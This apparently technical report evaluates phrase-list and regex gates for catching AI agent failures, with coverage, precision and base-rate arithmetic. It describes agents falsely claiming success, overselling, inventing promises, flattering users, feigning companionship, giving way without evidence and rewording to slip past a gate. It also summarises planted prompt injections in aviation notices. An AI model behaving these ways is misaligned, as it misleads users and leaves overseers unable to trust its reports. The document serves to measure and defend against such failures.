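Opus 4.6 writes out reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before it answers or acts. According to the analysis, the decline happened because the model was thinking less. On this theory, an agent with little room to reason picks the action that takes the least effort, such as stopping, asking, or blaming someone else. Claude estimated the length of the thinking from a signature stored with each block, which had tracked the length closely (a correlation of 0.97) in the 7,146 blocks where both were available. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 by the end of the month. Between 5 and 12 March, the thinking text disappeared from the local logs.

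Claude estimated that most of the fall had happened by late February, but the guard's first matches came on 8 March, so the timing fits only loosely. The guard probably started running around that date, in which case its log can't show when the behaviour changed.

Cherny replied that hiding the thinking text affected only the display. He named two other changes. One was adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn. The other was a lower default for effort, the setting that balances reasoning against speed. Cherny later read another user's transcripts and wrote that those sessions had used high effort throughout. Adaptive thinking seemed to be the cause there, since the turns in which the model invented facts contained no reasoning.

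Complaints were widespread by then. Fortune (2026) reported that many developers and heavy users found Claude worse at following instructions and more likely to take shortcuts. Anthropic published its findings on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The table lists the causes given there alongside the other suspected causes. The guard's daily log covers 8 to 25 March.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Did Anthropic confirm it as a cause? |
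|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking became the default | Not listed |
| 4 March | Default effort went from high to medium | Yes; reversed 7 April |
| 5–12 March | Thinking text disappeared from local logs | Not listed |
| 26 March | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Yes; fixed 10 April |
| 16 April | A new instruction limited the length of messages | Yes; reversed 20 April |

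The effort change is the only confirmed cause early enough to explain any of the 173 matches. It took effect four days before the first match, and it supports part of the theory, since lower effort means less thinking. But Anthropic didn't connect it to the phrases in the guard, and Laurenzo had reported, in a comment that VibeCodeHQ quotes, that no combination of effort settings had changed the behaviour the guard was catching. Her tests were informal, but they are the only direct evidence, and they suggest that the effort change isn't the full explanation. Adaptive thinking is another possible cause, which Anthropic has neither confirmed for these sessions nor ruled out.

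The analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy, because the estimated depth varied by hour of the day. Anthropic denied that the changes were related to a shortage of computing power, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, concluded from Anthropic's account that the faults lay in the software around the models rather than in the models themselves. *Auditing a Moving Target* would call the effort change version drift. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box, but one user replying to Cherny noticed only when output quality "nosedived", and lost about a day's work.

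If medium effort caused the matches, they should have dropped soon after Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April. The log can't be used to check this because its daily counts stop on 25 March, a week before the rest of the data.

### Match counts as a warning

The analysis proposes that Anthropic track the rate of such matches across its users as an early warning that a model's behaviour has changed. This is probably a better use for a phrase list than blocking responses. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't tell them from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. A count of fixed phrases would have given it a steadier measure to compare from week to week.

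A warning count also remains useful despite false matches that would make a gate a nuisance. If an agent innocently writes "pre-existing" five times a day, a jump to 30 still means that something has changed. The operator then has to find the cause, which may be a new model setting or just a new project with a lot of old bugs.

In Vanik's case, though, the phrases gave a late warning. In the week of 9 February, the agent read 5.2 files for every file it edited. The following week it read 2.8, and the ratio never recovered. The first guard match came about three weeks later. A change in the type of work could also have lowered the ratio, but a developer can track it without first seeing a failure or writing a list of phrases.

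To serve as a warning system, Vanik's log would also need a fixed list of phrases and the number of responses on each day. Each phrase he added could raise the count even if the agents behaved as before, and the published script doesn't record when he added them. An operator who extends the list should rerun the new version over old responses before comparing periods. The analysis doesn't give daily response totals either, so the 43 matches on 18 March may reflect worse behaviour or just more work.

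Counting without blocking is also better, because an agent that receives a repair message may reword its next attempt, lowering the count without behaving any better.

Suppose a team's agents send 1,000 responses a day, and two usually match. If matches were independent, ten or more would occur in one day by chance about once in 20,000 days. In practice, matches cluster. A single broken test can lead a dozen agents to report the same "pre-existing" failure within an hour, so the team should count the separate problems the matches refer to before deciding that the model has changed.

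## What share of failures do such rules catch?

In published tests, such rules catch anywhere from zero to 100 percent of failures, sometimes with the same method. Kim and colleagues' learned filters caught 99 percent of one model's TypeScript errors and 4 percent of another's. Most of the variation comes from the type of failure and from how closely the test data resemble the data the rules' author worked from.

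Coverage also means little without a false alarm rate, since a gate that blocks every response catches every failure. Several rules with high published coverage also flag many good responses.

### Chat responses

The most direct evidence comes from the llm-dark-patterns repository on GitHub, where waitdeadai tested the repository's own scripts on public data. One test used DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of manipulative behaviour from chatbots. In May 2026, waitdeadai sent DarkBench prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a model from the same family label the responses, and ran the scripts on them.

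One DarkBench category is user retention, in which the chatbot tries to keep the user attached to it, for instance by posing as a friend. The judge found this in 79 percent of the responses to the relevant prompts, or 85 responses. The existing rules caught none of them. waitdeadai had written those rules for a coding agent's closing messages, where user retention takes the form of phrases like "let me know if you need anything else". Sonnet's chat responses used phrases like "your daily companion", which the rules didn't include.

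The rules improved a lot once they had the right vocabulary. In *eval(darkbench-v2)*, waitdeadai describes the next step, which was to set aside a random fifth of the responses and write a new rule from the rest. The rule had patterns for talk of companionship, emotional openings and emotional closings. On the 22 held-out responses in this category, it caught 11 of 16 failures, a coverage of 69 percent, with a precision of 0.79.

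With only 16 failures, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 86 percent. The held-out responses also came from the same model and benchmark as the ones waitdeadai used to write the rule, so they show only that the rule can catch failures in similar responses. An operator using a different model would have to test it again.

The new rule's precision of 0.79 is only slightly better than the 0.73 that flagging all 22 responses would have given. The rule flagged 14 responses, 11 of them correctly, and the 3 it flagged wrongly were half of the 6 good ones. Flagging everything would also have caught every failure, so it would have scored 0.84 on waitdeadai's headline measure, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and coverage), against the new rule's 0.73.

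The first test for another DarkBench category, claims of human experience, used the wrong rule. It blocked phrases like "as an AI assistant", which is nearly the opposite failure, so it flagged responses that correctly disclosed they came from an AI. waitdeadai then wrote a dedicated rule that flags strong claims of human experience in any response, and milder ones unless the response discloses in its first 400 characters that it comes from an AI. The new rule had a precision of 1.00 and a coverage of 0.08. Those figures are consistent with catching one of 12 failures, so the perfect precision comes from a single correct flag.

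After waitdeadai rebuilt the older script on a new engine with fuller word lists, its catches in the same category rose from 7 to 36, a coverage of 54 percent. Its precision was 66 percent, but picking responses at random would have given about 62 percent, the share of responses in that sample that were failures.

Sonnet 4.6 flattered in only 1.8 percent of responses. None of the 22 held-out responses contained flattery, so the flattery rule's coverage couldn't be calculated from them. A later test used flattery written for the purpose, and the rule caught 17.5 percent of it. The rarer a failure is, the more responses an operator has to label to measure coverage reliably.

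All these tests have the same weaknesses. One developer wrote the rules, chose the data and did the scoring. The tests used one target model, and waitdeadai acknowledges that a judge from the same family may share that model's blind spots.

### Logs of several agents working together

waitdeadai's other test used a public collection of more than 1,600 logs, or traces, in which several AI agents work together on a task. Its labels cover 14 kinds of failure. One kind is missing or incorrect verification, where the agents fail to check their work or check it wrongly. This is the closest match for `no-vibes`, the script that blocks completion claims without evidence.

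`no-vibes` had 49 percent coverage and 23 percent precision on 954 traces labelled by a language model, and 92 percent coverage and 73 percent precision on 19 traces labelled by people. waitdeadai emphasizes the better result and calls the script a strong catch.

The 19 traces don't support that. The percentages imply that the script caught 11 of the 12 failures but also flagged 4 of the 7 good traces, for a total of 15 flagged. Flagging 15 traces at random would catch at least 11 of the failures about 12 percent of the time, so this result could easily be luck.

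Much of the gap in precision may come from different base rates of failure. Failures made up 63 percent of the human-labelled traces. In the larger set they can't have made up more than 38 percent, because at any higher rate the false alarms implied by a precision of 23 percent would outnumber the good traces. Coverage depends only on the failures, so the base rate can't explain its fall from 92 to 49 percent. The labels and the mix of traces are likelier causes. A model and a person may disagree about what counts as incorrect verification, and 19 traces are too few to represent seven agent systems well.

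Other scripts did much worse on the 954 traces:

| What the script looks for | Failure in the labels | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion claims without evidence | Missing or incorrect verification | 49% | 23% |
| Unsupported time estimates | Actions that don't match the reasoning | 15% | 47% |
| Stock closing phrases | Stopping too early | 1% | 17% |
| Claims to have used a tool, without its output | Actions that don't match the reasoning | 0.3% | 100% |

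Nine more scripts that waitdeadai had matched to failures in this collection produced no measurable result. Some of the pairings were weak. For example, an unsupported time estimate isn't evidence that an agent's actions contradict its reasoning, so there was little reason to expect high coverage from that pairing.

waitdeadai's main explanation is that the scripts expect one closing message, while each trace is the full text of a long collaboration. That mismatch can cause errors in both directions. In a long log, some agent is likely to write "done" or "fixed" somewhere, so a rule that searches the whole text will flag good and bad traces alike. A rule that reads only the end has the opposite problem. The script for needless permission requests reads the last 520 characters, which in a trace may not include a closing message at all. Running the scripts on each message separately would be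 a fairer test, and waitdeadai lists it as the next experiment.

waitdeadai built the scripts for ordinary Claude Code sessions, but neither DarkBench nor the traces contain any. The repository cites one user's record of a working day with Claude Code, which lists seven cases where the agent recognised a problem and carried on anyway. The user caught six and a tool caught one. Seven cases are too few for an estimate, and the record leaves out any that nobody noticed.

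### Planted faults in a refund desk

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided disputes over labels by planting the faults. The test simulates a customer-support desk that handles refund requests. A script carries out each request correctly, and a second program makes one change to a correct run to create a faulty one. The test set contains 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, and 100 correct runs.

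Eight hand-written rules then checked every run. They are ordinary code, not regular expressions, and they examine the agent's tool calls rather than the wording of its reply to the customer. For example, one rule flags a refund made without a successful eligibility check, and another flags a refund of the wrong amount.

The rules caught 200 of the 300 faults (67 percent) and flagged none of the correct runs. They caught all 125 loud faults, which left the customer with the wrong outcome. They caught 75 of the 175 silent faults (43 percent), where the outcome was right but the agent broke the procedure or misinformed the customer.

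| Planted fault | Caught by the eight rules | Changes the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without an eligibility check | 50 of 50 | No |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 50 of 50 | No |
| Policy lookup for an invented product | 50 of 50 | No |
| Stopping before a decision | 50 of 50 | Yes |
| Fetching the order again instead of the refund policy | 0 of 50 | No |
| Adding an invented promise to the reply | 0 of 50 | Yes |

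The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. They caught 67 percent overall because Mohammadi planted all six types in equal numbers. If half of an agent's faults were invented promises, which the rules miss, the same rules could catch at most half of the agent's faults.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the correct runs were built to obey all eight rules. Even if they were a fair sample of real work, 100 runs without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent. Mohammadi calculates that if 5 percent of runs were faulty, a 3.6 percent false alarm rate would cut precision from 100 percent to 49 percent.

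Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule to catch the agents that fetched the order twice. It requires the exact sequence of steps in the correct script. It caught all 50 of those faults and still flagged none of the correct runs, though it could not have flagged any, because those runs came from the same script.

The ninth rule did much worse on a real agent. Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model, handled 60 requests, and 47 passed both the original eight rules and a check of the outcome. The ninth rule flagged 27 of those 47. In 25 of them the agent had escalated the case more than once, and in 17 it had escalated without checking eligibility (some involved both). Some of the 27 may be real failures, because the written procedure says to escalate when a customer isn't eligible, and an agent that never checked couldn't know. But the rule was meant to catch wrong lookups, and it mostly flagged runs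 that departed from the script. Other rules added to fix a gap in one test set are likely to have the same problem.

A gate that reads only the response could catch at most a third of these faults without false alarms. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the reply to the customer is word for word the same as in the correct run, so no pattern can tell the two apart.

Mohammadi showed that coverage can be misleading, using an LLM judge that saw only the request and the reply. For the four types of fault that don't change the reply, the judge flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs at exactly the same rates, so it had detected none of these faults.

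Mohammadi therefore recommends taking the share of faulty runs that a check flags and subtracting the share of matching good runs it flags. waitdeadai's data have no matched pairs, so they allow only a rough version of this calculation. In the human-labelled traces, the completion-claim rule flagged 92 percent of the failures and 57 percent of the good traces, a difference of 35 points. The difference for the new user-retention rule is 19 points.

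Of the planted faults, the invented promises are most like the failures that a pattern gate targets, because the evidence is in the wording of the reply. They came from a list of four sentences, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." A regular expression for those four sentences would catch all 50 cases, but an operator couldn't infer from that whether it would catch a promise that wasn't on the list. An LLM judge that saw every step and was told to check each one caught only 9 of the 50. It flagged the sentence about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 appearances.

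### Adding more patterns

An operator whose rules catch few failures can write more patterns. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of adding patterns to a system that screens documents rather than responses. The documents are skills, which are reusable instructions for agents. Skills go out of date when the software they mention changes, so the system uses regular expressions to find the parts that could go stale, such as version numbers and web addresses.

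When the researchers went from 7 families of patterns to 15, coverage rose from 13 to 33 percent on 174 changes proposed by a language model, and from 45 to 78 percent on 107 real changes taken from software registries and changelogs. The false alarm rate stayed at zero. The improved system also caught all 7 changes in a set from outside the original categories, while the earlier system caught none.

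These gains probably wouldn't carry over to prose. The new families cover items such as command-line options and configuration file names, which have a fixed form, so one pattern can match many cases. Changes described in ordinary sentences were harder to extract, and even the 15 families missed two-thirds of the model-proposed changes.

Each extra pattern also risks more false alarms in a simple response gate than in the system that Fan and colleagues built. The gate blocks a response as soon as a phrase matches and no exemption applies. Their system doesn't raise an alarm just because it finds a version number. It first compares the number with evidence of what has changed, and filters out mentions that don't affect how the skill works.

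False alarms therefore add up as the list grows. Suppose an operator runs 30 rules that each flag 0.5 percent of good responses. If the false alarms are independent, the set flags about 14 percent of good responses, even though each rule looks harmless when tested alone.

### From coverage to what the user receives

An operator mostly wants to know how many bad responses will still get through, and how many good ones the gate will block. Both depend on the base rate b, along with the coverage c and the false alarm rate f. Precision follows from these three as before, and the share of delivered responses that are still failures is:

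remaining failures = (1 − c) × b / ((1 − c) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b))

This assumes that the gate discards what it blocks, with no second attempt. Here are the results for 1,000 responses and a gate with 60 percent coverage and a 2 percent false alarm rate:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before the gate acts | 100 | 20 |
| Failures blocked | 60 | 12 |
| Good responses blocked | 18 | about 20 |
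| Precision | 77% | 38% |
| Failures delivered | 40 | 8 |
| Failures as a share of delivered responses | 4.3% | 0.8% |

The gate catches the same proportion of failures at both base rates, but it blocks more good responses per failure caught when failures are rarer. At a base rate of 10 percent, it blocks 18 good responses and 60 bad ones, which many operators would accept. At 2 percent, it blocks about 20 good responses and 12 bad ones. It blocks equal numbers of good and bad responses when b = f / (c + f), which for this gate is a base rate of 3.2 percent.

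A 2 percent false alarm rate is optimistic for some of the rules above. The completion-claim rule flagged 4 of 7 good traces. At that rate, if 2 percent of traces were failures, only about 3 percent of its flags would be correct. Lower false alarm rates are possible, though, as vnmoorthy's gate showed on the turns used to tune it.

### How common are the failures?

The best available estimate of false success comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research lab Transluce. Transluce found overselling in 34.7 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, including 1.8 percent where it was severe, meaning that the agent misrepresented its success blatantly or with serious consequences. In 3,627 of the lab's own sessions, 5.7 percent had overselling and 0.1 percent had severe overselling.

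These rates are per session, but estimating a gate's precision requires a rate per response. The *SWE-chat* collection has 6,000 sessions and more than 63,000 user prompts, or between 10 and 11 prompts per session. If each prompt leads to one finished response and each affected session contains one bad response, severe overselling occurs in about 0.17 percent of responses. At that rate, the gate in the table would have a precision of about 5 percent, or 19 false alarms for every true catch.

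If milder overselling also counts, the same calculation gives a base rate of 3.3 percent and a precision of about 51 percent. The base rate would reach 10 percent only if each affected session had about three bad responses. That may happen in some projects, but 2 percent is a better default for planning, and the rate should be well below that for a rule aimed only at severe cases.

The share caught depends on what the operator counts as a failure. In one of Transluce's milder examples, an agent listed a navigation link under "Verified working" without being able to see the page. It had written the link into the code and deployed it, so it had some reason to expect the link to be there. Transluce rated this a close call. An operator who wants to block such messages has far more failures to catch than one who cares only about fabricated test results.

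These rates are themselves estimates. Claude Opus 5 labelled the sessions using a detailed rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol rechecked the severe cases. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Opus 4.6, an older model. The rates ranged from 62 percent of Haiku 4.5 sessions to 17 percent of Opus 4.7 sessions, though Transluce warns that the models were doing different work and some of the samples were small. Switching models could change an operator's base rate severalfold, which would also change the gate's precision.

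At these base rates, reducing false alarms improves precision more than adding patterns does. For the gate in the table, at a base rate of 2 percent, raising coverage from 60 to 90 percent would lift precision from 38 to 48 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2 to 0.5 percent, with coverage unchanged, would lift precision to 71 percent.

The false alarm rate is also easier to measure, because good responses are plentiful. To be 95 percent confident that a rule flags no more than 0.5 percent of them, an operator must run it on about 600 good responses without a false alarm. waitdeadai's held-out test of the user-retention rule had 6 good responses, the human-labelled traces had 7, and Mohammadi used 100.

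## Why do the rules miss failures worded in new ways?

A pattern rule can match only the wordings written into it, and most of those come from failures already seen. waitdeadai's tests of the flattery rule show how much worse such a rule can do on new examples, and for which kinds of failure.

### The flattery rule on new examples

waitdeadai's headline measure, F1, is high only if precision and coverage are both high:

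F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

The rule scored 0.667 on the responses that waitdeadai used to write it, but 0.298 on 58 new examples. It caught 7 of the 40 failures in the new set, a coverage of 0.175. It flagged none of the 18 good responses, so its precision was 1.00. With so few good responses, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent.

The first score was weak evidence because waitdeadai's DarkBench responses contained only about two cases of flattery, neither of them in the held-out portion. Catching one failure out of two with no false alarms gives an F1 of 0.667. waitdeadai labelled the score unvalidated and built the 58 new examples to check it.

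The new examples follow published classifications of sycophancy, the research term for telling people what they want to hear. Researchers use the term for several behaviours that have little wording in common, and the rule caught only one of them reliably:

| Type of sycophancy | What the response does | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | Starts by complimenting the user or the question | 0.83 |
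| Face-saving agreement | Protects the user's self-image instead of giving an honest view | 0.08 |
| Giving way over several turns | Abandons a position because the user keeps objecting | 0 |
| Endorsing a false statement | Treats the user's false claim as true | 0 |

The rule caught seven failures in total, so its coverage of 0.83 on opening praise must mean that it caught 5 of 6 such cases. It therefore caught only 2 of the other 34 failures.

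The overall 17.5 percent depends heavily on this mix, which waitdeadai chose and which may not resemble any real agent's. If four-fifths of an agent's sycophancy were opening praise, the same rule would catch about two-thirds of all its sycophancy. With only six cases of opening praise, the rule's true coverage of it could be anywhere from about 36 percent to nearly 100.

### Six causes of misses

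A rule can miss a failure for several reasons, and more patterns help with only some of them.

| Cause | Example of a miss | Would more patterns help? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "The artifact is in place", when the rule looks for "done" | Yes, one wording at a time |
| A different register | "Your proposal shows exceptional judgement", when the rule looks for "great idea!" | Yes, with a list for each setting |
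| Text outside the window | Praise in the fourth paragraph, when the rule reads the first 240 characters | No, but a wider window would |
| Another language | "¡Qué idea tan brillante!", when the rule has only English phrases | Yes, with a list for each language |
| A failure that spans turns | "I've removed the column", after the agent had correctly said that the billing system needs it and the user simply objected | No |
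| Facts absent from the text | "Because 91 is prime, it has no divisors except 1 and itself" (91 is 7 × 13) | No |

### Misses that the operator can fix

waitdeadai gives the synonym in the table as an example of a sentence that gets past the completion-claim rule. It describes the synonym as less harmful than "done" because it doesn't say that anyone verified the work. But a user who reads only the closing message would probably take the two to mean the same thing.

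A new pattern for that sentence would still miss "you're all set" and "that takes care of the bug". Reordering the words can also cause a miss. The rule for "all tests pass" doesn't catch "the tests all pass", because it requires "all" to come before "tests".

Filters that block exact copies of training text have the same problem. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) blocked every exact match with common passages of a model's training text. The model still produced near-copies with altered spelling or spacing, or with "&" in place of "and". Normalising the text would undo the spacing changes but not the synonyms.

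The style of language changes with the setting, and that change can replace all the words a rule matches. This is why waitdeadai's rules for a coding agent's closing messages caught none of the 85 user-retention failures in chat responses. A separate list for each setting fixes this, but the operator can write one only after collecting failures from that setting.

The flattery rule also misses familiar praise when it falls outside the part of the response that the rule checks. After the first DarkBench test, waitdeadai made the rule check more of each response, at the risk of more false matches. The same rewrite added an exemption for opening praise followed by disagreement, as in "Great question, but this plan would lose data." This exemption removed all five false alarms the earlier version had raised on the writing set.

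The flattery rule also caught none of three Spanish failures, because its patterns contain only English words. Three cases alone would prove little, since a rule with 17.5 percent coverage would miss all three more than half the time. The completion-claim rule had the same language gap until waitdeadai added its Spanish and Polish word lists.

Translating an English list into Spanish is a reasonable start, but the operator also needs a log of Spanish failures, because an agent's habitual phrases in Spanish may not be translations of its English ones.

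### Misses that no phrase list can fix

An honest agent would also write "I've removed the column" if it had found out that the billing system doesn't need it. The response is a failure here because the agent changed its position without new evidence. A rule applied to a single response can't detect this, whatever phrases the rule matches.

Letting the rule check earlier turns helps a little. hexisteme's rule does this, but it also requires a phrase like "you're right", and the agent in this example never explicitly concedes. To catch this failure, a gate would have to detect that the new position contradicts the old one, and no particular set of words marks a contradiction. The gate would also have to determine who was right, because giving way to a user who is right is good behaviour.

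The sentence about 91 has a similar problem, because it becomes true if 91 is replaced with 97. A pattern general enough to match both versions blocks a correct answer, while a pattern that names 91 catches only one of countless possible falsehoods.

Software can sometimes supply the missing fact. A short program can test whether a number is prime, and vnmoorthy's gate looks for a test run in the session record. In both cases, a pattern finds the claim and software checks it against something outside the response. This works for the few kinds of claim that a program can check, but a program can't check whether a user's business plan is sound.

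A list of phrases can catch some face-saving agreement, because wording like "anyone would have done the same" recurs. But the same words can also be an honest opinion, and an agent can spare someone's feelings in many other ways.

waitdeadai tried to extend the rule anyway, with new patterns for giving way and for face-saving agreement. Coverage on the writing set rose from 0.18 to 0.60. The starting figure suggests that this writing set was the earlier held-out set, which could then no longer serve as a test.

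waitdeadai therefore wrote a fresh set with new phrasing, on which two judges agreed about every label. There F1 rose only from 0.231 to 0.296, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Those scores are what the rule would get if it caught 3 of 23 failures before the change and 4 afterwards, with no false alarms. At 60 percent coverage it would have caught about 14. Most of the new patterns had evidently captured the phrasing of particular examples.

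waitdeadai didn't release the new version, and concluded that regular expressions can't close this gap. The fresh set is too small to rule out a modest improvement. But for failures that span turns or depend on missing facts, the conclusion follows from what the rule reads, and a larger test wouldn't change it.

### Estimating the wordings not yet seen

An operator can't list the wordings that haven't appeared yet, but can estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It needs only two counts from the log: the number of failures, N, and the number whose wording occurs exactly once, N₁. The Good-Turing estimate is:

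chance that the next failure has a new wording ≈ N₁ / N

If 70 of 200 logged failures used a wording seen only once, about 35 percent of the next failures will use a wording not yet in the log.

Of the 200 failures in the log, 70 have wording that no other failure shares. Whichever failure arrived last, its wording would have been new only if it was one of these 70. If the next failure is drawn in the same way as the others, its wording has about a 35% chance of being new.

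So even if the operator writes a perfect pattern for every wording in the log, the rules will catch only about 65 percent of the next failures that have a recognisable wording. This figure excludes failures that span several turns or depend on missing facts, which the operator has to count separately.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same wording. If the operator compares whole sentences, nearly every failure will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100 percent. A more useful rule is to count two failures as the same wording if one pattern, specific enough to use in the gate, would catch both.

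The method can also show whether patterns for the rare wordings are worth writing. The chance that the next failure repeats a wording seen exactly once is about 2 × N₂ / N, where N₂ is the number of wordings seen exactly twice. If 15 wordings were seen twice, the 70 patterns for wordings seen once would together catch about 2 × 15 / 200, or 15 percent, of future failures.

That is a small gain for 70 rules. If each has the same 0.5 percent false alarm rate as in the earlier example of 30 rules, the 70 rules would flag about 30 percent of good responses. If 2 percent of responses are failures, only about one in a hundred flags would be correct. The operator should write rules for the wordings that recur and skip most of the others.

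A log of 200 failures gives only a rough estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same method to study facts that appear only once in a model's training data, and states a limit on its error. With 95 percent confidence, the estimate is off by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N)

For 200 failures, the limit on the error is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee only places the true share between 0 and 71 percent. Guaranteeing an error below 10 points would take about 2,600 failures. The actual error will usually be much smaller than the limit, because the limit has to hold for every possible distribution of wordings. Still, the operator should read 35 percent only as "a substantial share".

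### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that failures are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Agents can violate both assumptions.

Failures in one session are often related. A stuck agent may give the same excuse three times in an afternoon, which makes the log look more repetitive than the agent's behaviour is over many sessions. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which a process picks items at random from a huge pool and repeats each one several times before picking another.

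Suppose the process repeats each item two, three or four times. The next item is new only when a run of repeats has just ended, which happens about a third of the time. But at most two items in the record can appear exactly once, because only the runs at its two ends can be cut short. For a record of 200 items, the Good-Turing estimate is therefore at most 1 percent, while the true figure is about 33 percent. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. An operator can reduce the error by counting each wording only once per session.

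The other assumption fails when the model drifts. Suppose the provider updates the model, and a third of its failures now come from new habits. All of those failures have new wordings, as do 35 percent of the rest, so the share of new wordings rises from 35 to about 57 percent. Nobody could detect this change from the old log. A gate that sends responses back for revision can also cause such a change, if the agent learns to reword what it was going to say.

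The operator can test for drift by comparing the estimate with the next batch of failures. If the estimate was 35 new wordings in the next 100 failures and there were 57, the difference is probably not due to chance, and the operator should start a new count from recent failures. This check requires someone to find failures that the gate missed, because the gate's matches contain only wordings already on the list.

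### One pattern on 36 models

A pattern that works well on one model's responses can fail on another's. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured this in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They gave 15 sets of questions to 36 open-weight models, told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and used a regular expression to extract the answer from that line.

The expression's failure rate depended on the task as well as the model. On mathematics questions with free-form answers, it failed on more than 60 percent of responses from Llama-3 70B and about 20 percent from Qwen-3 32B. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage, its failure rate was close to zero for many of the medium and large models.

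Some of the unreadable responses were wrong anyway. The table shows how much each model's measured score on the mathematics questions fell because the expression missed correct answers. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Model family | Percentage points lost, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 11.1 (1B), 2.6 (3B), 0.8 (8B), 29.0 (70B) |
| Gemma-3 | 6.8 (1B), 1.2 (4B), 1.4 (12B), 1.1 (27B) |
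| Qwen-3 | 5.8 (0.6B), 5.3 (4B), 7.9 (8B), 7.8 (14B), 2.6 (32B) |

An operator who tested the expression on Llama-3 8B would have found it nearly perfect, but it would have done 29 points worse after an upgrade to the 70B model in the same family. Larger models generally followed the format better, so this drop shows that model size doesn't reliably predict when a pattern will fail.

These patterns look for wording that the researchers wanted, whereas a response gate looks for wording that the operator doesn't want. Both fail when a model phrases something in a way the pattern's author didn't expect. Extracting answers was easier, because the researchers told every model exactly what to write and had adapted the expression to the models they were testing. Today's best models would probably follow the format more closely than those did, but that wouldn't help a gate in the same way, because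 nobody tells an agent to phrase its failures in a fixed form.

The errors also distorted comparisons between models. Llama-3 70B fell about 13 places in the mathematics ranking of the 36 models. An operator who switches models and sees fewer gate matches could similarly misjudge the new model, which may behave better or may only word its failures differently. Reading a sample of the responses that the gate let through would help to tell which.

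### A screen that matched none of the new texts

New wording can defeat a list even if the model stays the same. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, Brooker (2026) studied official notices that warn pilots of hazards such as closed runways. Each notice has coded fields and a free-text field. If a language model summarises the notices for a flight crew, an attacker could plant misleading free text, such as a suggestion that a closed runway is open.

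As part of one defence, Brooker screened the free text with a fixed list of patterns for such wording. Although this screen checks inputs, its patterns have the same weakness as a response gate's. It matched all 40 notices in the initial set. Brooker then froze the defence and prepared 40 more notices with newly written misleading texts in the same style, and the screen matched none of them.

The drop from 100 percent to zero is less precise than it looks, because each set used only 12 different misleading texts, several times each. The second result is therefore 0 of 12, which is consistent with a true match rate of up to about 22 percent. The screen and the new texts also came from the same study, and those texts may differ more from the old ones than another writer's would.

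The new texts were nearly as effective as the old ones at misleading the models. Without any defence, seven models passed planted content on to the crew in 73 of 280 responses to the old texts and 62 of 280 responses to the new ones. Brooker infers that the style of the texts misled the models more than any particular wording did, but the patterns could match only the wording.

The screen's misses also made the models flag fewer attacks. Brooker's defence put the screen's result into the model's instructions, so when the screen missed a planted text, the model was told that no conflict had been detected. With only an instruction to trust the coded fields over the free text and report anything suspicious, the seven models flagged 231 of the 280 new attacks. With the screen added, they flagged 201.

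The effect was largest in the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, whose flags fell from 23 to 11 out of 40. GPT-6.2 Astra was the only model whose count didn't fall. Brooker recommends that a screen report what it finds and output nothing otherwise, because a model may treat "no conflict" as clearance.

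## How do pattern rules compare with learned classifiers?

A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score a response as good or bad. It works without a list of phrases, so it might handle new wordings better than a pattern rule. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested small classifiers and LLM judges on false success, and used regular expressions to prepare the data.

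### Tasks with known outcomes

The data come from two benchmarks, or sets of test tasks for agents. In both, a program checks whether the agent completed the task, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the response.

In tau2-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and another model plays the customer. A program then compares the final database with the one the task required. If the agent reports a refund of $686 and the database has no refund, the agent has failed the task. Advani collected 9,876 records of these conversations, called trajectories, from eight model families. The agents succeeded in 8,146 and failed in 1,730.

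In AppWorld, agents handle email, payments, shopping and music through simulated apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and tests check what it actually changed. Advani kept 1,879 trajectories in which the agent failed and reported a status. The agent reported success in 1,425 of them (76 percent). That share covers only the two agent designs that ever reported failure. Advani excluded two others, which reported success every time they finished.

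The share of failures that agents in tau2-bench falsely reported as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45 to 48 percent in the airline and shop domains, but 3 percent in the phone company domain, where the simulated customer can check the result. Checking may discourage false claims, although one domain is too few to rule out other explanations.

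### Patterns that sort known failures

The tau2-bench program shows that a task failed, but not whether the agent admitted it. Advani checked this by running two regular expressions on the closing messages of the failed conversations. One matches claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The other matches admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed".

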